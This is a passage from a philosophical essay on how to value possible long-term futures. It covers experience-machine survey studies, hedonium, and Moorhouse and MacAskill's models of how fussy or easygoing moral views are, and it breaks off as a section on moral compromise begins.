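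Nozick returned to the subject in 1989 with a more ordinary example. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but he never finds out that critics laugh at him behind his back, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for a child, however happy it felt. Nozick also thinks that most of us would accept slightly less total happiness for a life that got better over time, though he allows that a vastly greater total might change our minds.

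Nozick asks whether life on the experience machine would be the best life, or tie for the best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture. If we refuse to plug in, we show that we don't consider it the best life available to us, but we may still think it is a very good one. His argument therefore supports pluralism, but it gives much less support to Yudkowsky's claim that a future of feelings without their objects would be worth almost nothing.

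### Who refuses, and why

Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. When Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original description to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 71 per cent chose it in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, who used a shorter description.

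Some of them refused for reasons Nozick did not have in mind. About a third of the students who refused in Weijers's study had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could share. Philosophers seem no better at keeping to the story. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr questions their supposed immunity to bias and reports failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

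Status quo bias is another possible explanation, since real life is what people already have. Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2011) that it was the best one. Felipe De Brigard tested it in 2010 by reversing the question. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each version of the story to about 24 students. 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent still preferred to stay when it was the life of a millionaire artist in Monaco.

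De Brigard concluded that people dislike giving up the life they know, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still explains people's refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine by factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion, and he adds that people find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But people in Second Life meet other real people, which Nozick's machine doesn't allow. The groups in De Brigard's experiment were also small, and with 24 students, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

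Basil Smith objected in 2011 that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine also leaves behind everyone they have ever known. Wanting to keep one's family is a reason to stay, much like the attachment Cohen defended, and it would be odd to call it a bias.

Weijers tried to write a story in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that most of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. About 55 per cent of the students thought the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves.

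The new story changed several things at once, so its result doesn't show that bias explains most of the refusals. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) separates the effects of these changes. Clearing irrelevant features out of Nozick's story raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger added 12 points, and removing the status quo added another 12. Since 84 per cent had refused at the start, removing the status quo accounts for about one refusal in seven. If choosing for a stranger also works by weakening people's attachment to their present lives, status quo bias accounts for somewhat less than a third of refusals. These shares are rough because they come from comparing different groups of students.

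Weijers then tested how much other people matter. He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them much more enjoyable experiences than real life but no contact with real people, and 42 per cent said they should. A further 101 people read the same story, except that all their friends and relatives had already entered machines of their own and could never be contacted again. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept. For many people, then, much of the reason to choose reality seems to be the people in it. This fits a pluralist view that counts friendship as a good better than it fits Nozick's talk of a deeper reality.

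In all of Weijers's versions, the machine offered more pleasure, so a person could value reality and still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. In *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) therefore rewrote the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or had assumed the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The form didn't offer "it makes no difference", the answer a strict hedonist would give, but only one of the 73 gave an explanation that suggested this view.

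This is good evidence that most people give reality some weight. It doesn't show how much, because even a very small preference can settle a choice between two equally happy lives. De Brigard's results suggest that the weight is limited. As Cosker-Rowland points out, far more people were willing to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco, so pleasure also matters a great deal to them.

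None of these studies covered a single experience repeated forever. Participants compared whole human lives, and life in the machine is full of variety. The results are therefore relevant to Yudkowsky's future of illusions but provide very little evidence about his future of repetition.

### The hedonist's case

A hedonist can accept all these results. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument against hedonism works best as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and perhaps the best explanation is that contact with reality is good in itself. The hedonist can reply that losing touch with reality usually harms us, so we learn to value the truth even in the rare cases where it brings us no benefit.

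She can explain our love of variety in the same way. Suppose a man eats the same dish three nights in a row and gets 10 units of pleasure from it on the first night, 8 on the second and 6 on the third. If he had eaten a different and equally good dish each night, he would have had 30 units instead of 24. The variety was worth 6 units, all of them pleasure. Hedonium never tires of anything, so it gets 10 units every time and would gain nothing from variety.

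Her main argument is that if felt quality is what makes an experience good, two experiences that feel exactly the same are equally good, so the millionth repetition is as good as the first. Whoever has the millionth repetition doesn't remember the earlier ones and can't be weary of them. We find the idea tedious because we picture ourselves watching the whole series, which nobody has to do.

Comparing bliss with pain makes this argument hard to reject. Suppose someone suffers the same hour of agony a thousand times, forgetting it completely each time. The last hour would still seem very bad, even though it contains nothing new. A pluralist therefore has to explain why repetition should make bliss less good if it doesn't make agony less bad.

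She might say that pain is bad in itself but that pleasure is good only as part of a varied life. This is coherent, but it seems to imply that a baby's contentment is worth nothing if the baby dies before doing anything else. A more moderate reply is that each repetition is as good for its subject as the first, but the future as a whole lacks other things that matter. Most pluralists could accept that, though they would be conceding that the bliss is worth something.

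In his account of boredom, Yudkowsky describes the human taste for novelty as one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, so the hedonist can also ask why the use of whole galaxies should depend on it. He would answer that evolution produced all our values, including our liking for pleasure, and that we have no others to judge with. The hedonist may reply that pleasure is different, because anyone who feels it can tell directly that it is good. A pluralist can agree that feeling pleasure shows us that it is good, but deny that this shows nothing else is good.

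Some thoughtful people accept the hedonist's conclusion, including those friends of Carlsmith's who would be content with a universe of repeated bliss. One of Yudkowsky's readers saw no reason not to choose such bliss once people had done what they could about suffering elsewhere. Yudkowsky expects such a future to look dull and pointless to us, but these people understand the idea and don't see it that way. Their disagreement doesn't prove that hedonism is true. Each side could predict that the other would change its mind if it thought for long enough.

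### Whether exact copies add value

The hedonist assumes that a trillion repetitions of an experience contain a trillion times as much pleasure as one. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or only one. If they have only one, a universe of identical pieces of hedonium contains a single blissful experience, and filling another galaxy with more of them adds no pleasure.

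Bostrom argues that two exact copies of an experience count as two experiences, not one. One of his reasons is that the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible experience probably occurs somewhere. If exact copies counted only once, hurting someone would never add to the world's suffering, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. Relieving pain would be pointless for the same reason. He also suggests that in intermediate cases the number of identical experiences is a fraction.

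His conclusion is only about how many experiences there are, so someone could agree that a trillion pieces of hedonium have a trillion experiences and still hold that each new copy adds less value than the last. If this view also applies to pain, a doctor deciding how urgently to treat a patient would need to know whether the patient had an exact duplicate in a distant galaxy. If it applies only to pleasure, its defender again has to explain why repetition affects pleasure and not pain.

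A rule against exact copies would do little to protect variety anyway. Suppose hedonium has 100 small details, and designers can set each in two ways without affecting the pleasure. They could then make 2¹⁰⁰ different versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The result would be no more interesting than the video game whose pixels change colour, so someone who wants a varied future has to want differences that matter.

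### Diversity that nobody notices

Such differences may or may not also be good in themselves. Imagine two universes, each with two inhabited planets too far apart ever to learn of each other. In the first, both planets have the same civilisation, down to the same books and jokes. In the second, the two civilisations are quite different, and everyone is just as happy. Nobody benefits from the difference, so someone who thinks the second universe is better values diversity for its own sake, and Thomson would ask them whom it is better for.

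The case for valuing diversity in itself is easier to make about things than about people. If two libraries hold exactly the same books, the loss of one destroys no knowledge. But each person on the identical planets has her own life, and it would be strange to tell her that her life adds less to the world because someone she will never hear of is living the same one.

If diversity is good only because people enjoy it, a mind with an intense but false feeling of novelty has everything that matters about novelty. To object to a future of one perfect experience, a pluralist has to say that real variety has some value apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. She should then be willing to make someone slightly less happy to create a difference that nobody will ever notice. Many people might accept a small sacrifice like this, but few would accept a large one. This suggests that a lack of diversity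 alone would not make a blissful future worthless.

### Worthless, good or best

Yudkowsky's three futures may get different verdicts. In the table, the pluralist who adds goods also caps each one, and the pluralist who multiplies goods includes variety, contact with reality and enjoyment among those goods.

| | Hedonist | Pluralist who adds | Pluralist who multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most pleasant experience, repeated for ever | Best | Good but far from best | Worthless |
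| Varied feelings of love and discovery, without their objects | Good, and as good as the real thing if it feels the same | Good but far from best | Worthless |
| Real discoveries that nobody experiences | Worthless | Good only if discoveries have value without a conscious mind | Worthless |

To separate the first two verdicts, suppose we could either fill an empty galaxy with hedonium or leave it as bare rock, without making anyone worse off. Someone who thinks hedonium is worthless should be indifferent. Someone who would choose the hedonium, even without enthusiasm, thinks it is worth something, though she may also think it is far from the best use of a galaxy.

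Yudkowsky's phrase "almost nothing of worth" could fit a score of 0.01 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, though one per cent of the best feasible future might still contain far more good than there has ever been on Earth. He seems to mean something harsher, since he compares futures that lack our values to a universe of paperclips. That judgement is convincing for discoveries that nobody experiences, which a hedonist also considers worthless, but much less so for repeated bliss, which is good for whoever feels it. The middle verdict also fits how most people weigh reality against pleasure, but it depends on the ceiling. Without a ceiling, a pluralist who adds goods together may have to agree with the hedonist that hedonium is best.

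The verdicts have different implications for a compromise proposed in Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019). A utilitronium shockwave is an expanding wave that converts all the matter it reaches into whatever produces the most pleasure. The compromise would let one spread through the rest of the universe while people carry on with varied and very happy lives in their own region. This would avoid killing anyone, whereas a classical utilitarian with enough power would, as Carlsmith points out, use everybody's atoms for hedonium, at least in theory. He worries separately about how the galaxies are used, and thinks that turning nearly all the reachable ones into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste even if everyone's rights were safe.

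Someone who thinks hedonium is worthless would think the shockwave is worthless too. A hedonist would regret only the small region it left out. People who hold the middle verdict would prefer the shockwave to empty galaxies, but before endorsing it they would want to know what else the galaxies could hold.

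## How much of the possible value an ordinary good future would have

Common-sense utopia would leave nearly all the galaxies empty, so what else they could hold matters here too. Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote their essay about this utopia in August 2025, as part of a series for the research organisation Forethought.

The series calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives this century by the average value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and surviving futures average 0.1, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The expected value is then 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it only to 0.1, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. If ordinary good futures scored high enough to bring the average to 0.9, that second change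 would add only 0.08.

### Scoring a future with a gamble

The scores come from lotteries, like the traveller's scores for Bangkok and Cardiff. A future scores 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the threshold for a mostly-great future at 0.5 and the threshold for a near-best future, or eutopia, at 0.9.

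A low score implies that some gambles that risk extinction are better than a guaranteed wonderful future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say that anyone should take them. A person can hope for one prospect over another and still think that choosing it would be wrong, for instance because it would risk other people's lives.

*No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures comes close to the best on that view, and fussy if only a narrow range does. The test uses the futures that might come about if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. If fewer than about 1 per cent of these are mostly great on a given view, that view is fussy. The next essay in the series, *Convergence and Compromise*, considers whether people might still reach a narrow target by agreeing about what is good or by bargaining.

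### Flaws that a happy society might not notice

Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with serious moral flaws, such as slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments. Often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the same is true today. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. People with very different moral views also see catastrophes in the modern world. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality.

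Perhaps wealth and freedom would cure such flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a view they call easygoing liberalism, on which wealth and freedom would be enough to make common-sense utopia at least mostly great. In reply, they list flaws that could persist there because nobody would have a reason to complain.

One possible flaw is that the society is too small. A galaxy of flourishing people might be worth billions of times more than one flourishing solar system, but expanding into the galaxy need not make anyone already alive better off, so people might never want to do it.

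An ordinary good future could also lose much of its possible value because its people may be wrong about population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose they can support either 10 billion people with a well-being of 100 each or a trillion people with a well-being of 5 each. The total view adds up everyone's well-being, which gives 1,000 billion for the smaller population and 5,000 billion for the larger. A critical-level view first subtracts some positive level from each person's well-being, then adds up the results. If that level is 10, the smaller population is worth 900 billion and the larger is worth -5,000 billion. A society that chose the smaller population when the total view was correct would lose four-fifths of the value it could have had. If it chose the larger one when the critical-level view was correct, it would create something worse than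 an empty world.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find similar risks in how people treat digital minds. If owners could do whatever they liked with them, as people do with software today, the minds might be much worse off than they could have been. But if the minds had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they would soon outvote human beings, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. There are also several ways to divide up space. If the first to arrive could keep whatever they claimed, a few people might own almost everything. Equal shares might leave many resources with people who waste them. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most galaxies as a nature reserve, which others would see as the loss of nearly everything.

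Other societies on the list fill the universe with identical lives, fix their values for ever before thinking hard about them, or ban the most valuable goods, as most countries now ban recreational drugs. Others might care less about later generations merely because they come later. Suppose people in 2100 value each year 2 per cent less than the one before, and could gain 1 unit of value at once by taking half a unit from every year between 2300 and a million years from now. They would accept the trade, because the discounted losses add up to only about 0.4 units. Without discounting, the losses come to about half a million units.

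These cases make it plausible that a contented society could be missing something important. They are weaker evidence that it would be missing most of what matters, because each flaw would remove that much value only on some moral views. A hedonist doesn't mind if lives are identical, and an environmentalist doesn't mind if galaxies are empty. The list doesn't show that there is a single view on which every item would be a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option is safe, meaning great on most reasonable views.

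### Multiplying five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several fairly independent factors, which would explain how a future could lose most of its value through one flaw. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th, which they use here as the best feasible future, scores about 0.48.

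We can work out from this how many futures would be mostly great. The chance that the product of five such factors exceeds x is

1 − x × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x.

Half of 0.48 is 0.24, so L is about 1.427 and the chance of reaching half of the top value is 1 − 0.24 × 4.10, or about 1.5 per cent. If we average the same five factors instead of multiplying them, about 69 per cent of futures reach half of the top value. We calculated these two shares, the medians and the column for averages from the model, and they do not appear in the essay.

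| | Factors multiplied | Factors averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures with at least half the value at the 99.9th percentile | 1.5% | 69% |

Elsewhere, the essay defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile. By that standard, the shares are about 0.6 per cent for the product and 62 per cent for the average. The gap is still large, so the model supports Moorhouse and MacAskill only if multiplying is the right way to combine the factors.

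Multiplying factors is clearly right when one determines how much another counts. On the total view, for example, a future's value depends on the share of available resources that people use, the share of those that goes to beings who can be well off, and how much well-being each unit produces compared with the most it could. A future that achieves a tenth on each has a thousandth of the possible value. But happiness, autonomy and diversity needn't combine this way. Multiplying them implies that a happy population loses almost all its value as its diversity approaches zero, which many pluralists would deny.

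Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison with a person in chronic pain supports a milder assumption, because it puts that person nearer to a typical life, which is far from worthless. If a flaw can remove at most half of the value, so that each of the five factors falls between 0.5 and 1, the share of mostly-great futures rises from 1.5 to about 14 per cent.

The factors may also not be independent. For example, a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may be more likely to get population ethics right. In the extreme case, where all five factors always equal one another, the expected product is 1/6 and about 13 per cent of futures are mostly great. Mostly-great futures are still a minority in both variants, but they are roughly nine times as common as in the original model.

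One critic objected that the model has no futures worse than extinction, although a society could spread suffering across the galaxies. Adding such futures would lower the average value of the future. It would also make a larger future more dangerous, because a society with more resources could do more harm.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a common bias makes mostly-great futures seem closer than they are. People often think a particular job or house would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and find many other things to improve. We may be making the same mistake when we imagine a society free from war and poverty. But the bias could also work the other way, because people who get used to good things may underrate them. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might see a lot of room for improvement only because they had stopped noticing how well off they were.

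### When twice the resources produce twice the value

The five-factor model doesn't determine which moral view is correct, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the kinds of moral view a person might hold. On linear views, the most value that people can produce grows in proportion to their resources. They estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia occupies one solar system among about 10²² stars, so it would achieve roughly 10⁻²² of that value even if it used its system as well as possible.

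On a linear view, an ordinary good future would fall short of the best possible one even if it filled the universe. Each large region adds its value independently of the others, so some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. For a hedonist, that arrangement is hedonium. For a pluralist, it might be a planet with a long and varied history. A pluralist who thinks an exact copy of that planet would add less value than the original doesn't have a linear view.

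Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best arrangement is probably far better than nearly all the others, because value per unit of resources has a heavy-tailed distribution. If so, a happy and free civilisation that filled every galaxy could still achieve almost none of the possible value. Suppose the best use yields 1,000 units of value from each unit of resources and ordinary good uses yield 1. A civilisation that devotes all its resources to ordinary uses would achieve 0.1 per cent of the possible value. To be mostly great, it would have to devote about half its resources to the best use.

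As evidence for this premise, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all have heavy tails, as does the good that different health programmes do for the same money. Experiences may be similar. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss associated with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. They suspect both men of exaggerating. In a survey they cite, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense.

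The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Citation counts don't measure a paper's value, and we can infer little from a person's most intense hour about how much good a rich society could sustain all the time. A second-best experience with half the value of the best would also still count as mostly great. The premise requires the best uses of resources to be much better than the ordinary ones that free and wealthy people would choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains and that other minds might be capable of far better experiences. They may be right, but nobody has yet observed such a mind.

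Moorhouse and MacAskill add that anyone unsure whether the distribution has a heavy tail should act as if it does, since a mixture of a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution has a heavy tail. The mixture does have a heavy tail, but that doesn't imply that mostly-great futures are rare. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that good uses of resources differ little in value, in which case half of all futures are mostly great, and a 10 per cent chance that they differ enormously, in which case almost none are. The overall chance of a mostly-great future is then about 45 per cent. They also define the best feasible future from a well-informed point of view, and someone with that point of view might know which possibility was true.

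*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a related claim, that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. It finds that the claim isn't adequately supported by the idea that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others. One reason is that such large differences can make mostly-great futures rare without making all other futures nearly worthless. In the example with 1,000 units, a civilisation that devoted 10 per cent of its resources to the best use, perhaps because a tenth of its people cared about it, would get about 10 per cent of the possible value. If it devoted 30 per cent, it would get about 30 per cent.

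### Fanaticism and ceilings on value

Linear views also have a consequence that many people find absurd. Suppose we can have common-sense utopia for certain, or a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If a near-best future is worth 1, a linear view values the gamble at about 10⁻⁵ and common-sense utopia at about 10⁻²², so the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times better. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it ranks tiny chances of enormous value above a certain, very good outcome.

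Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone with a linear view can still refuse such gambles. This answers the charge that a linear view requires recklessness, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the gamble isn't better in the first place. Their method works out how much each future is worth from which gambles are better, so a person who is sure that common-sense utopia is better than the gamble has grounds for rejecting the linear view. Another option is to accept that two happy galaxies are twice as good as one, but give up the independence condition and rank gambles more cautiously. Moorhouse and MacAskill exclude this by considering only views that satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

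The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this usually doesn't make a view easygoing, though many people would expect a good society to be able to get close to the ceiling without using every galaxy.

The most natural ceiling on value applies to the universe as a whole. But the universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose the value of the whole universe is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of good in it. Suppose also that other civilisations already supply x = 10, and that humanity can add at most 0.001 to x. If humanity adds only half of that, it achieves 50.01 per cent of the increase in value it could have achieved. The curve is almost straight over so small a range, so this view is linear in practice and as fussy as the others.

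A ceiling on value makes a view easygoing only if it applies to humanity's own contribution and is low enough for us to approach. Suppose that x flourishing solar systems are worth 1 − e^(−x), whatever happens elsewhere. Common-sense utopia, with x = 1, is then worth 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63 out of a possible 1, so it is mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's general objection is that such views can favour an option that is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose distant civilisations contain either 0 or 4 units of good, with equal chances, and we can't tell which. A steady plan adds 5 units in either case. A variable plan adds 9.1 if they have 0 units and 1.1 if they have 4. The universe's total is then 5 or 9 under the steady plan, and 5.1 or 9.1 under the variable plan, with equal chances. The variable plan is at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some.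 But if we value only our own contribution, by the formula above, the steady plan is worth 0.99 and the variable plan averages only 0.83.

This is a strong objection to such a view if the view is about which universe is better. The objection seems weaker if the view is about what humanity should be satisfied with, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are asking about value.

### Adding up the bad with the good

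Views with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution also have to combine good things with bad ones, such as lives of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to do this. Separate aggregation applies the ceiling to the goods and a similar limit to the bads, then adds the results. Joint aggregation first subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the limit to what remains.

The table compares them with a linear view. Its figures are calculated using the formula 1 − e^(−x) for goods and its negative for bads. These calculations are based on the assumptions that a star's worth of bads is exactly as bad as a star's worth of goods is good, and that there are 10²² stars in 20 billion galaxies.

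| Future | Linear | Ceiling, separate | Ceiling, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 10⁻²² | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Every star good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every star good except one, which is bad | About 1 | 0.37 | About 1 |
| A million good galaxies and a million bad ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same two million galaxies, and common-sense utopia around one more star | 10⁻²² | 0 | 0.63 |

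Separate aggregation makes a view fussy because tiny amounts of bad greatly reduce a future's value. A civilisation that filled the universe with flourishing people but used one star in 10²² for something bad would score 0.37, so it would not be mostly great. The same fraction of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion would be a few millionths of a cent. If there is no limit to how much bads can subtract, and each bad star subtracts a full point, that one star makes this civilisation no better than extinction.

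Joint aggregation avoids this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that it is probably the only version of these views that is easygoing. They object that when the million good galaxies and the million bad ones balance exactly, it implies that the future is as good as extinction, but that adding one happy solar system makes the future mostly great, even though a million galaxies of misery remain. On a linear view, the extra solar system also tips the balance, but it adds only 10⁻²² to the future's value.

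They also think any real limit on how bad things can get is implausible. Suppose a world contains 10 units of bad and nothing good. With separate aggregation, it is worth −0.99995. Adding a trillion more units of bad would lower its value by only 0.00005, while adding a thousandth of a unit of good would raise it by 0.001, so doing both would count as an improvement. With joint aggregation, a gamble with a 50% chance of cancelling the existing suffering and a 50% chance of adding vastly more would raise the expected value from about −1 to about −0.5.

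Removing the lower limit causes a different problem. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, extinction is better than survival whenever the chance of the worst is above about one in 10,000, even if the best future is otherwise certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that the most plausible easygoing view should so readily imply that extinction is better. This doesn't show the view is false, since anyone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for enough suffering already has some reason to worry about survival.

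A different kind of easygoing view measures bads as a proportion. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed views on which the value of a population depends on both its average well-being and its size, with each additional person adding less than the last. One such view multiplies average well-being by a function of population that has a ceiling. One bad star among 10²², or one happy star added to two million galaxies, then barely changes the average. When a reader suggested this, MacAskill agreed that it avoids the sudden change. But he objected that the ceiling would still have to exclude the rest of the universe, that the value of adding a life would depend on unrelated lives elsewhere, and that the view would probably make early extinction look very good.

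These are serious problems, but the proposal is close to how people ordinarily judge societies. We look at the share of people who are unhappy, so we don't think a country of a hundred million is worse than a village just because it contains more unhappy people.

Value could also keep growing without limit, but ever more slowly. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views of this kind because they consider them less plausible and fussier than views with a ceiling. Suppose that x flourishing solar systems have a value of ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + 10²²). Common-sense utopia scores only 0.014, but a flourishing galaxy of average size, with about 500 billion stars, scores 0.53 and is mostly great. On a linear view, the same galaxy scores one 20-billionth. So on at least one view in this group, a much wider range of futures is mostly great than on the linear view, although this view too has to leave out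 the rest of the universe and account for bads.

### Averaging across moral views

Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling might combine several views. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views, using scores chosen for illustration.

| | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
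| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533. The essay says that it is therefore as good as a 54 per cent chance of the best feasible future. The figure should be closer to 53, but common-sense utopia counts as mostly great either way.

But a utility function has no natural unit. Setting extinction to 0 and the best feasible future to 1 on every view assumes that the difference between them is equally important on all three. We could instead assume that the difference between the worst and best feasible futures is equally important on all three. Or we could compare the views in pairs. On both the linear view and the view with only a ceiling, the badness of suffering is proportional to its amount, so perhaps the worst future is equally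 bad on both. If so, we would multiply every score on the linear view by 10,000. Good futures seem to have the same value on the two views with ceilings, so we would leave those scores unchanged.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use such scales to compare two options. A safety-focused option offers a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, 90 per cent of common-sense utopia and 5 per cent of extinction. An upside-focused option offers a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. The next table shows the results calculated from the illustrative scores, as fractions of the combined value of the best feasible future. Eutopia is treated as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

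| What the views agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difference between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| The difference between the worst and best futures | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| The pairwise comparisons | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The person's credences are the same in every row, but common-sense utopia goes from mostly great to nearly worthless compared with the best, and the upside-focused option goes from far worse than extinction to ten times as good as the safe one.

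Moorhouse and MacAskill reject scales that depend on the best or worst feasible future, because those futures depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always scores 1, that discovery shrinks the linear view's score for any project of a known size to less than a billionth of what it was. The linear view would then have almost no influence on the choice between such projects, even though only our estimate of the universe's size had changed.

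They find it more plausible to scale the views so that value typically varies between outcomes by the same amount on each, given a fixed set of probabilities. On this scale, they calculate that the safety-focused option is only slightly better than the other. With both this scale and the pairwise one, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the others. They tentatively conclude that the linear view should have the most influence when all the options are better than extinction.

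The pairwise scale gives the linear view so much influence that credence hardly matters. Suppose someone gives the linear view a credence of only 1 per cent and divides the rest equally between the other two. Common-sense utopia still scores less than 0.01, because the linear view's stakes are 10,000 times larger. Anyone who rejects the linear view as fanatical has good reason to reject a method in which a small chance that it is true decides nearly everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a possible reply, that people with unbounded views should have little influence in our universe. Before learning what the universe was like, these people would have wanted most of their influence in universes where they could create far more value, perhaps even an infinite amount.

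### A tiny fraction of an enormous amount

All of these scores assume that we can compare any two prospects, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a very substantive assumption. Someone might find common-sense utopia better than a 20 per cent chance of the best feasible future and worse than a 70 per cent chance, but be unable to rank it against the chances in between. She would then have no single score for it and couldn't say whether it is mostly great. People who agree with Thomson that nothing is simply better than anything else would not accept even the 20 and 70 per cent limits.

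Critics have also questioned what follows if value is fragile. If the value of the future is the product of 100 factors that each equal 0.5, it is about 10⁻³⁰, and perfecting one factor only doubles it. One reader argued that people should therefore pay more attention to the possibility that value is not so fragile, because then preventing a disaster could save almost all of the best outcome's value. MacAskill replied that the objection is much weaker with only five factors, and that people might improve several together. He also denied that we can simply compare percentages of the best future across moral views, since that again assumes the best future is equally important on every view.

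*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited readers to put questions to Moorhouse. He acknowledged in reply that measuring futures as fractions of the best future can give the wrong impression. A score of 0.00001 makes a future sound barren, but he said its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far. On a linear view, that score would mean 10¹⁷ flourishing solar systems, or about 200,000 galaxies, if people used their resources in the best possible way.

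## How to steer towards a good future without one fixed target

People who want more than a tiny fraction of the best feasible future face two difficulties. They disagree about which future is best, and if value is fragile, a powerful agent with slightly wrong values could create a future worth little. Three proposals avoid relying entirely on one target. People with different values could divide resources among themselves, aim for a society that can work out where to go next, or pursue their target, whatever it is, less aggressively.

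### Compromise between moral views

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet people have built many aeroplanes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses whether people would aim at the best future in the same way, and argues that they probably would not agree on what it is. People with very different views value health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal, and they have done little moral reflection so far. Their views could diverge as they reflect more, just as two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even two convinced hedonists would aim at the same future only if they agreed on which experience is best and what kind of brain or computer produces it most efficiently.

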